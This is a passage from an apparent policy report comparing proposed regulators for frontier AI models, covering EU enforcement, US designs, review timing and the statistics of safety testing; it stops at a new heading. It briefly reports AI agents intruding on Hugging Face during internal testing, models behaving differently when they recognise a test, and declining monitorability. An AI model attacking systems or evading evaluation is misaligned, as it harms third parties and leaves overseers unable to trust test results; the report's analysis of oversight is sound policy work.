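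The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler calls misleading in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* because they were demanding. Companies whose models the Act classes as posing systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, also had to answer questions about their extra duties. The Office also appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models.

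Critics thought the Office had been too passive. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company's blog post, according to a report in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai (高 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Office had no power to enforce the Act when the intrusion happened in July, but that does not explain why it waited until October to ask questions about the incident. By then OpenAI had moved from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6, so an inquiry into a model may finish only after its developer has replaced it.

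The whistleblower channel could reduce the Office's dependence on companies' announcements, because an employee may know about an incident months before any outsider. Nobody can yet judge whether employees will use the channel, or whether 36 evaluators could investigate many reports while also testing models.

National authorities, which will enforce most of the rules on high-risk uses of AI, are further behind. Each member state was supposed to name a single contact point by 2 August 2025, but Yicai reports that only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of one by March 2026. The omnibus has since postponed most of the high-risk rules, which gives the other countries more time but means their readiness has not yet been tested.

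No developer is known to have changed a model or delayed a release because of an order from the EU's AI Office. Some developers may have prepared more carefully because a fine was possible. Polluters in Gujarat responded to severe penalties only where the regulator regularly threatened to impose them, so the effect of the EU's fines will probably depend on whether companies expect them.

### What three years of observation can show

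It is easier to find an oversight body's weaknesses from a short record than to show that the body is adequate. A single refusal by Anthropic showed that a developer could shut out the UK institute, but even years of consent could not have shown that developers were unable to do so. Similarly, the June decision showed that an American government could act on a model without giving much weight to its own evaluators.

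All three bodies also belong to larger organisations that want their AI industries to grow. Critics of the Atomic Energy Commission attacked a similar arrangement in nuclear power. No proof has emerged so far that commercial goals changed a particular test result, but most results are secret, so outsiders would be unlikely to find it if it existed.

The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that these bodies are adequate. If the yearly risk is low, three years without a catastrophe are likely even if oversight is useless. The danger also changed during those years. The UK institute said its July 2026 incident was the first time it had seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. The years before it mainly involved models that were less able to do such things, so they are a poor guide to how the same institutions would cope with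 stronger models.

A more useful figure would be the share of dangerous faults that evaluators find. The UK and American bodies already test some models together, and they could estimate this share by first testing the same model separately. If the British team found 12 dangerous faults and the American team found 10, with 6 on both lists, the British team would have found 6 of the Americans' 10. This suggests that it finds about 60 per cent of all such faults, so the total would be about 20. Together the teams would have found 16 and missed about 4. The method assumes that the teams search independently. If they use similar techniques, they will tend to miss the same faults, and the number missed will be higher than estimated. Even so, the two governments could publish the estimated share without revealing any of the faults.

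## Proposed designs for AI regulators, compared with the evidence

Several proposals for a more regular way to restrict frontier models appeared in the months after the export controls of June 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by mid-July the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind broadly agreed that outsiders should test frontier models before release, and that an institution should be able to limit access to the most dangerous ones. Most of the remaining disagreement is about who should fund and control that institution.

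### A self-regulator on the FINRA model

The design with the most support among developers is an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed it in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Industry would provide most of the money, so that the body could afford scarce specialists and large amounts of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

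The body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier-class. Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States. The body would update its tests about every three months and eventually write secret ones, so developers could not train their models to pass. It could coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

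Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a body that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In July it was still unclear who would fund that body or what tests it would run.

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses them, monitors trading for manipulation and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

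Studies of the brokers FINRA supervises have found repeated misconduct. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used FINRA's public records to follow American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 per cent had a record of misconduct, and these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit more. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of those who did found another in the industry within a year. In 2021 Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob studied brokers who had complaints deleted from their records through FINRA's arbitration system. These brokers were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct, so the deleted complaints had probably been useful warnings.

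FINRA also missed the financier Allen Stanford's fraud, which ran until 2009 and cost investors billions of dollars. A 2009 review for FINRA's board found that at least five sources had warned FINRA about him between 2003 and 2005. Staff had been unsure whether the investments fell within FINRA's jurisdiction.

These studies do not show how much misconduct there would be without FINRA, because nearly every firm is under its rules and there is no comparison group. They were possible only because FINRA publishes individual brokers' records, and no AI oversight body publishes anything similar about developers.

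FINRA is also a weak comparison for AI because it has more than 3,000 member firms and can expel one with little loss of income. If five AI developers shared a body's costs equally, it would lose a fifth of its income by expelling one. The nuclear industry's self-regulator, INPO, is a closer match because it had few members and each could suffer from another's accident. INPO's record supports Hassabis's design, but only where a regulator with legal power backed INPO. In the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, Boeing's own employees approved its work under pressure from managers. This is evidence against any version of the design in which developers choose the people who judge their models.

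Hassabis also does not explain who would decide whether the voluntary tests had proved reliable, or by what standard. Developers would have a reason to delay that decision, because the tests would become compulsory once they were judged reliable.

Hassabis wanted the body to be operating before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), but by early December it had not begun work. The Treasury plan seems to have changed. In September, Stavros Gadinis described it as a body reporting to a Treasury official in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026). That week President Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

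### What a FINRA for AI would have to settle

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* considers the FINRA model reasonable but lists five unresolved questions about independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement. Its authors include former AI chiefs of the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

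Industry funding may compromise independence, according to the article, because it resembles the arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities. FINRA addresses this concern with a board on which public members outnumber industry members. But public members can develop conflicts of interest over the years, which critics call "composition drift".

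An older natural experiment suggests that who pays for a rating matters a good deal. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while Standard & Poor's went on charging investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie found that in between, Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings than Standard & Poor's did. Once Standard & Poor's also charged issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Together with the Gujarat audits, this is fairly strong evidence against letting developers pay evaluators directly. It is weaker evidence against charging developers a compulsory fee regardless of what the evaluator finds.

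FINRA provides no precedent for handling national security risks, because its examinations do not produce state secrets. An attacker could use an AI body's findings to misuse a model, and the body would be a prime target for spies because it would have access to every developer's unreleased models. If it became too secretive, it would turn into a branch of the intelligence services without their safeguards, but the government might learn of a dangerous capability from an adversary if the body avoided sensitive subjects.

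A body funded by American companies could lack legitimacy abroad, because allied governments would be reluctant to accept it as the judge of international standards. The public at home may not trust it either if it ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. It would also depend on the companies for access and talent, since they let evaluators test models one release at a time and employ most of the people who could do the testing. The UK institute's experience with Mythos 5.1 shows that access can be a problem in practice. Measurement is difficult too, because benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once most of them score highly, and a certificate can be wrong after a model's next update.

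The article recommends separating three jobs: defining "safe" and "tested", providing shared testing equipment, and evaluation. Only funders outside the industry should pay for the definitions, while developers could pay for the equipment. This would protect the standards better than Hassabis's single body would, though somebody would have to find the outside money.

### An AI commission and the president's power to dismiss

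In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, prefers a government agency. He suggests a five-member commission, which would deliberate more than a single head and bring in more points of view. It could investigate companies, demand regular reports, write rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders against catastrophic threats. Courts could review its penalties and rules, and it would generally have to weigh costs against benefits. It might also have to report on the dangers within 90 days of its creation. Sunstein leaves open whether AI companies should fund it and whether it should license models.

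The events of June 2026 support this design, because a commission with published rules would have had to state which standard Anthropic's models had failed. A duty to weigh costs also counteracts the bias towards refusal in a regulator accountable only for safety. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had five members when Three Mile Island melted down, and the Kemeny commission wanted to replace them with one administrator. Cost-benefit analysis is also least reliable for rare catastrophes, whose probabilities nobody knows.

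The larger obstacle is constitutional. Since 1935 the Supreme Court had let Congress protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal unless they were inefficient, neglected their duties or committed misconduct. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court overruled that precedent 6–3. The case concerned a member of the Federal Trade Commission, but the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thinks the ruling almost certainly applies to other independent agencies. FindLaw reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, named the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the bodies whose independence was now at risk.

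On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four to keep the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026, describes both decisions). Congress cannot simply use this exception by giving the Federal Reserve responsibility for AI, because the Court added that Congress may not assign it regulatory powers only loosely connected with monetary policy (Jones Day, *SCOTUS*, 2026). The Court did not settle whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officials and civil servants, who would do most of an AI commission's testing.

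Sunstein thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that Congress could now create an independent AI commission. A president could publicly promise to dismiss members only for good cause, but no court could enforce the promise. Congress can still protect the commission's work by requiring it to publish its test results and give reasons for its decisions, and by letting the courts set aside decisions that ignore the evidence. These rules would make political interference easier to see, but they would not stop a president from dismissing commissioners.

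The ruling also weakens the FINRA model. A president cannot directly dismiss FINRA's governors, but can now dismiss the SEC commissioners who supervise it. The more power a private body has, the more closely the government must supervise it. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body may not use government power unsupervised. A private AI regulator that could block a release would probably need similar supervision, and the president could then influence it by dismissing its supervisors.

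Sunstein called the proposal preliminary, and it remains an outline. According to Gadinis, two senators have suggested other kinds of agencies. John Thune, a Republican, wants an office that could block a model's release, and Bernie Sanders, an independent, wants to pause development until a new cabinet department exists.

### Standards and auditors instead of an agency

Gadinis, who teaches law at Berkeley, concludes from the *Slaughter* ruling that the United States should not create an AI agency. Developers already write safety frameworks, publish documents about each model and sometimes let outsiders test it. Gadinis argues that the missing parts are a written standard and independent auditors who check that each developer has followed it.

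The proposed design is modelled on the body that sets international accounting standards, which more than 140 jurisdictions now require. It began in 1973 as a committee set up in London by professional bodies. For years the committee was not independent of the industry that paid for it, and the SEC would not recognise its standards until it changed. In 2001 the standard-setting board became independent, and its members gave up their other jobs for salaries from a separate foundation. Since 2009 securities regulators have been able to veto appointments to the board, but they have no power over its standards.

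Accounting also provides evidence that auditors work better when somebody inspects them. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of companies listed in America. Some foreign governments kept its inspectors out, which created a natural experiment. Phillip Lamoreaux found in 2016 that foreign auditors whom the board could inspect were more likely than those it could not to report serious problems at their clients.

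Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against invoices and bank statements. An AI auditor can confirm that a developer ran the tests its framework required, but it is harder to confirm that the tests would have caught the danger. An audit of procedure might have passed OpenAI's handling of the alert before the Hugging Face intrusion, since staff did respond to it. Accounting firms still depend on fees from the companies they audit, so copying their model completely would preserve the conflict of interest found in Gujarat.

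The design is less independent of the president than it seems, because the SEC sits on the monitoring board in Gadinis's example and the president can now remove SEC commissioners at will. A veto over appointments would still give the president much less influence than direct control of an agency. No known federal bill adopts the plan, although state laws have begun to create the auditors.

### Independent verification organisations

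Independent verification organisations (IVOs) could do this checking under several of the other designs. Their supporters argue that private bodies can hire experts faster than a government can, and can specialise in different risks. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists the American laws and bills on IVOs up to October 2026.

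| Law or bill | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted in May 2026 | Starts a voluntary pilot with up to five IVOs |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026 | Requires yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Enacted in September 2026 | Lets organisations earn official IVO status, but makes no developer use one |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted in September 2026 | Requires AI auditors to register by 2029 |
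| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted in April 2026 | Orders a study of whether IVOs would be useful |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced in December 2025 | Would create a voluntary licence for IVOs |

Only the Illinois law requires developers to accept audits, and yearly audits are slow compared with the technology. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between a leading developer's releases, so a developer could release six models between audits.

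Connecticut's law lets a company that passes verification use the result as evidence in its favour in a civil case. Rogers's study of medical devices linked a fall in injuries to the loss of a similar legal defence. By making lawsuits easier for companies to win, verification could therefore reduce the care it is meant to encourage.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay compulsory fees into a pooled fund. An administrator would choose and pay the evaluator, a separate body would license and inspect evaluators, and an arbitrator would settle disputes about access. An evaluator could report that a developer had given it too little information to reach a conclusion, so withholding evidence would not lead to a pass. Evaluators could not stop a release, but regulators, courts and insurers could act on their findings.

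The Gujarat experiment supports most of these arrangements, though it also suggests that accurate reports achieve little unless someone imposes serious penalties. Many of the supporting bodies do not yet exist. Kalkar and colleagues, whose own organisations work on AI evaluation, also want IVOs to look at everyday harms in workplaces and schools. That would serve more of the public, but it would also take up the time of the few people able to test for catastrophic risks.

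### Writing the American centre into law

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. Under the draft, the US testing centre, then called CAISI, would license IVOs to audit frontier developers twice a year for catastrophic risks. The draft would also override some state AI laws and protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. On 23 July the two representatives and four others introduced the oversight provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Under this bill, the Commerce Department would license the assessors, and the centre would develop evaluation standards.

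The best argument for the FRONTIER Act is that the government already regulates frontier models, but does so badly. The Institute for Law & AI objects that the government has used powers designed for other purposes, possibly unlawfully, and has given the affected companies no due process. The Foundation for American Innovation also praises the bill for leaving technical safety standards out of the statute, so that officials can change them without a new law. This avoids the problem Congress created when it tied smog rules to a single ozone standard.

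The Cyber Safety Review Board had no statute to protect it and was ended, which is a good reason to give the centre a statutory basis. But a statute would not give the centre enough staff. In comments on another framework that relied on the centre, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that developers could go ahead with a release if the centre missed its deadline. Such a rule restrains developers only to the extent that the centre can finish its evaluations on time. With about five frontier developers each releasing a model every two months, the centre would have about 30 evaluations to do a year. If each took 30 days, it would be running two or three at any time on a budget of $10 million to $15 million.

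The Institute for Security and Technology adds that, because there are so few developers, government evaluators might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. But they would work for a department whose main purpose is to promote American business, so they would have the same conflict of interest that the Atomic Energy Commission had.

Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act by early December. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

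### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed broader regulatory powers than any other developer has proposed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a limit on the pace of the whole industry.

Developers would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or private organisations that they license, would test the models. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the government could block internal training and use, as well as public releases, if the risk was unacceptable, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.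 Embedded evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. Developers could not use a much more capable new model to help build its successors until a waiting period had passed.

This power to block is wider than the one in a draft bill that Anthropic earlier offered to Congress. According to Kalkar and colleagues, that draft would have let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A regulator would have struggled to meet that test after the Hugging Face intrusion.

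The intrusion happened during internal testing, which strongly supports Amodei's proposal to cover internal models. It also supports embedding evaluators, who could have seen the early warnings. The government posted its own inspectors at nuclear plants after Three Mile Island for a similar reason. But embedded evaluators may come to think like the staff they work with. Kalkar and colleagues note that many evaluators already share social networks and ideas with developers' staff, and that disputes have begun over what evaluators may publish.

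Whether the evidence supports a waiting period depends on its length. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models. OpenAI took about seven weeks after the first sign of trouble to link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. A two-week wait would have ended long before anyone understood the problem, unless evaluators had used it to run tests that OpenAI had not. Officials would also have to define self-improvement. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether using a coding agent to improve model-training software would count.

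Amodei argues that voluntary rules are not enough because one careless company could endanger everyone. Anthropic would also benefit from rules that bind its rivals to practices it has already adopted. Stigler's theory gives reason to suspect this kind of motive, though the motive would not make his argument wrong.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised a comprehensive bill. One expert told Stanton that Trump would veto it, in which case supporters would need two-thirds of each house to override him. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes requiring embedded reviewers and government safety reviews immediately, and giving a commission six months to report on what else a law should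 contain.

### An international inspectorate

Domestic rules cannot stop a developer in another country. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. It would begin with joint tests by national institutes, then monitor whether countries kept to agreed safeguards, and eventually inspect data centres. Countries without certified regulation could not import the most advanced chips.

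The plan relies on the physical scale of frontier AI. Many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies in the world, whereas each controlled nuclear item has between six and 59 manufacturers. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if developers no longer needed enormous concentrations of computing power.

Pathogens cross borders, which supports an international approach, but the IAEA's history is less encouraging. In the 1980s, its inspectors checked the sites Iraq had declared but missed a secret weapons programme elsewhere, which became known only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency later gained wider powers in countries that accepted them. An AI inspectorate would likewise have to find undeclared data centres. Belfield's agency would also promote AI's benefits while policing its dangers, combining two roles the US Congress separated for nuclear energy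 in 1974.

No such agency exists. The United States and China have agreed to a hotline for reporting AI incidents, as Amodei mentions, but the hotline depends on each government being willing to use it and gives neither government a right to inspect.

### The designs compared

| Design | Who pays | Who appoints or chooses | Access to models | Power to stop a release | Provision for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
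| FINRA-style body (Hassabis) | Mostly industry | Not settled | Voluntary, later a condition of sale | Yes, once the tests are compulsory | New tests about every three months |
| AI commission (Sunstein) | Possibly industry | Not specified; normally the president, with the Senate's consent | Powers to investigate and demand reports | Emergency orders; licensing undecided | Risk report within 90 days |
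| Standards and auditors (Gadinis) | In accounting, a foundation pays the board and companies pay auditors | In accounting, regulators can veto board members | Whatever the standard requires | None for auditors | The board can revise its standards |
| IVOs (Kalkar and colleagues) | Compulsory fees from developers | A fund administrator assigns evaluators | A legal duty, with an arbitrator | None | Regular checks on evaluators |
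| FRONTIER Act | Congress funds the centre | The Commerce Department licenses assessors | Compulsory assessment twice a year | The assessment is not tied to each release | Officials can change technical standards |
| Amodei's legislation | Not specified | Government agencies or bodies they license | Similar to an employee's | Yes, including internal use | None among the five principles |
| International agency (Belfield) | Member states pay for the IAEA | Member states govern the IAEA | Monitoring, later inspections | Indirect, by withholding chips | Powers grow in phases |

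Most of the provisions for review cover tests, standards or evaluators, and none of the designs applies both parts of planned adaptation to the regulator itself. Hassabis's proposal comes closest, because its voluntary period could serve as a trial. For that, the body would have to record beforehand what share of hidden faults its tests must find.

### The case for no new regulator

Some people who accept that AI carries risks still oppose a new regulator, partly because they expect it to protect the largest companies, which can best afford to comply. The European Union's data protection law of 2018 provides some evidence for this. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that, for European users, websites cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used by 15 per cent in the week after the law took effect. Google and Facebook gained share, and the market became 17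 per cent more concentrated, although most of the effect had faded by the end of the year. Rogers's finding that many more new companies entered the device market after deregulation also supports this concern.

To limit this, all the main American designs cover only the most capable models or the largest developers. That protects small companies while they stay small, but a start-up that reaches the threshold would face the full cost at once. Established developers could also use their influence on the benchmarks to set that threshold.

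The Trump administration has generally preferred soft law. A 2026 White House framework promotes innovation without new regulatory bodies and would override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* reports that the June order was drafted with a compulsory 90-day review but signed with a voluntary 30-day one after companies objected. In the autumn, the administration and leading developers backed a voluntary accord that, among other steps, encourages companies to admit embedded evaluators. Soft law is easy to revise, but a company can also withdraw from it, as Anthropic did when it withheld a model from the UK institute.

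Lorica would use existing laws to govern AI within each industry, so a medical regulator would handle medical AI and a financial regulator would handle AI used in lending. These regulators know their fields, already have legal powers, and can see how people use a product. Most cannot see what happens inside an AI company before there is a product. Lorica partly accepts this gap, and would support requirements for companies to secure their training systems, watch for unauthorised activity by agents, and report serious incidents involving internal models.

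## Conditions for coping with severe AI risks

An advanced AI system might cause harm that spreads within hours, affects whole populations and cannot be reversed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation could not recover, and a lasting loss of human influence over the future. It treats these as possibilities to investigate, not as forecasts.

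Regulators often tighten rules after an accident, but they could not do so after an AI disaster from which nobody recovers. They would have to discover the danger in time, judge it without a record of earlier disasters, and have the authority to stop it. They would need independence from developers and politicians, who resist most when a decision is expensive. They would also need some influence over developers abroad, and measures to limit the harm if prevention failed.

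### Reviews that end in time

A review is useful only if its findings still apply when it ends. Leading AI developers release a new model about every two months on average. The research organisation METR (2026) measures progress by the length of the software tasks a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In METR's original data, that length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), METR has since estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The last column of the table assumes that the doubling time has halved accordingly.

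| Length of review | New models from one developer | Growth in task length, doubling every 7 months | Growth in task length, doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | None or one | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| One year | About 6 | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| Four years | About 24 | 116 times | About 13,000 times |

The four-year figures are calculations rather than predictions, and they rest on rough measurements. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated how long the other 26 would take them. But even on the slower trend, models would handle tasks more than three times as long at the end of an annual cycle as at the start.

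The EU's AI Act uses both of the longer intervals. Its annual review does not cover general-purpose models, and the European Commission's 2026 report on that review left the classification of some uses to later guidelines. Article 112 of the Act also requires a report by August 2028 on whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. That deadline is two years after the Office gained its enforcement powers, and one developer can release about a dozen models in that time.

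The 30-day American review is short enough to finish between releases. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that the order selects models by their hacking ability, so a model that is dangerous for another reason, such as its knowledge of biological weapons, might not qualify.

Steady trends can also hide sudden jumps. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberate way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the summer of 2026, never broke in, but that autumn's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, puts the newer model's record at 12 out of 12. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that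 the speed of progress surprised the institute. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards and nobody was defending the network, so the test measured the models' ability rather than what the public could do with the released products.

It is easy to run a five-hour test within 30 days, but harder to have a test ready that will still be difficult for the next model. Zero Energy can no longer show which of two strong models is stronger, because both always succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may measure some models late or skip them because its capacity is limited. An evaluator that starts designing tests only when a model arrives will probably run out of time, so evaluators need enough staff and computing power to keep developing tests between reviews.

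### What a delay buys

A developer can give evaluators more time by slowing down. Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. According to a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and better alignment, so that the model more reliably behaves as intended. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

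The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects it to have little effect on when dangerous abilities arrive. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate of two to three days' delay, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The delay is short in the group's model because Anthropic's other research continues.

Other measures might provide more time. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, examine waiting periods like the one Amodei proposes. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of computing power used to make AI more capable.

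| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous abilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence, AI far abler than people | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
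| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 15 per cent cap on computing for capability research | A rapid acceleration driven by AI research | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, and Larsen and Dean published their estimate through the project, so these figures do not independently confirm one another. If the model exaggerates how much AI speeds up research, all of them could be wrong.

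The number of days is also an incomplete measure, since a delay's value depends entirely on what people learn or build during it. If Anthropic makes its weights much harder to steal in those six weeks, the delay could be valuable even if it postpones dangerous abilities by only three days. Outsiders would need to verify the improvement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar point about an earlier slowdown when he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions.

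Delaying a technology can also harm people, even when the delay is justified, because patients, for example, receive a treatment later than they otherwise would have. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that policy must weigh a technology's benefits alongside its risks.

### Why a clean record proves little

Suppose a regulator wants to show that a model does something dangerous in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The regulator can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below p once this probability falls to 0.05, which happens when n is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, the regulator needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it needs about 47,000 in total.

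An evaluator can easily run 30,000 short conversations, but long tasks are expensive. The UK institute reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy had a median cost of $168. At that price, 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million, a third to a half of the American testing centre's annual budget.

The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Thirty thousand versions of nearly the same question provide little more information than one. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a study in which small changes to the form of a harmful request made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20 per cent of the time. Attackers deliberately look for such weaknesses. Even if each attempt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, an attacker who made 10,000 independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

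A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The UK institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

### Risk models and numerical limits

Aviation regulators could not prove through trials alone that aircraft are safe. According to Levy and Perl, a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. Confirming this directly by testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

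Engineers instead calculate the failure rate from the parts. If a function has three independent channels and each fails once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers can check each channel with only 3,000 failure-free hours. The calculation holds only if the channels fail independently. The Boeing 737 MAX software lacked the protection of independent channels because it relied on one sensor at a time.

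Nuclear engineers use similar calculations for whole accidents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plant loses mains power once in 20 years, its generators then fail to start one time in 100, and its remaining pumps fail one time in 50. The reactor core would be damaged 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.00001 times a year, or once in 100,000 years. If a flood also disables all the equipment once in 5,000 years, damage becomes 21 times as likely. Something similar happened at Fukushima, where the earthquake cut the mains supply and the tsunami flooded the backup generators.

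The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark is no more than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. Confirming that from experience would take about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, and American power reactors have run for only about 4,500. The regulator therefore has to check the risk calculation and the data on each component.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) compared five industries and found that all of them use fixed tests as well as numerical estimates. A reactor must survive a major pipe break even if the worst additional safety-system failure happens at the same time. An airliner must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the most critical point of take-off. The US Navy's submarine safety programme doesn't accept probability estimates as evidence for certification, because nobody can verify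 them.

AI regulators lack most of what these methods require. Engineers design a reactor's parts and can measure how often each one fails, but developers produce an AI model by fitting billions or trillions of numbers to data, and can explain little of how it works. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) adds that conventional risk assessment assumes people can identify most failures in advance. That is much harder for a system that people can use for almost anything. Cybersecurity is a closer comparison than nuclear power, because victims often hide attacks, and old data quickly become unreliable as attackers change their methods.

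Regulators haven't set the limit either. Levy and Perl found that no major AI framework states an acceptable failure rate. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define the term, as Jackson and colleagues point out. Developers mostly publish measures of what their models can do. These measures are the first input to a risk calculation, which also requires estimates of who would misuse those abilities, how often they would succeed and how much harm would follow.

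Levy and Perl propose that an authority set the acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions it applies to. A statistical tool would then estimate an upper bound on a system's failure rate without access to its internal workings. They demonstrate the method on an automatic braking system, but it does not cover deliberate attacks, which are among the main dangers of frontier models. Fixed tests are more practical for now, provided regulators remember that passing a test is little evidence about dangers it does not cover.

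### Authority to stop a model

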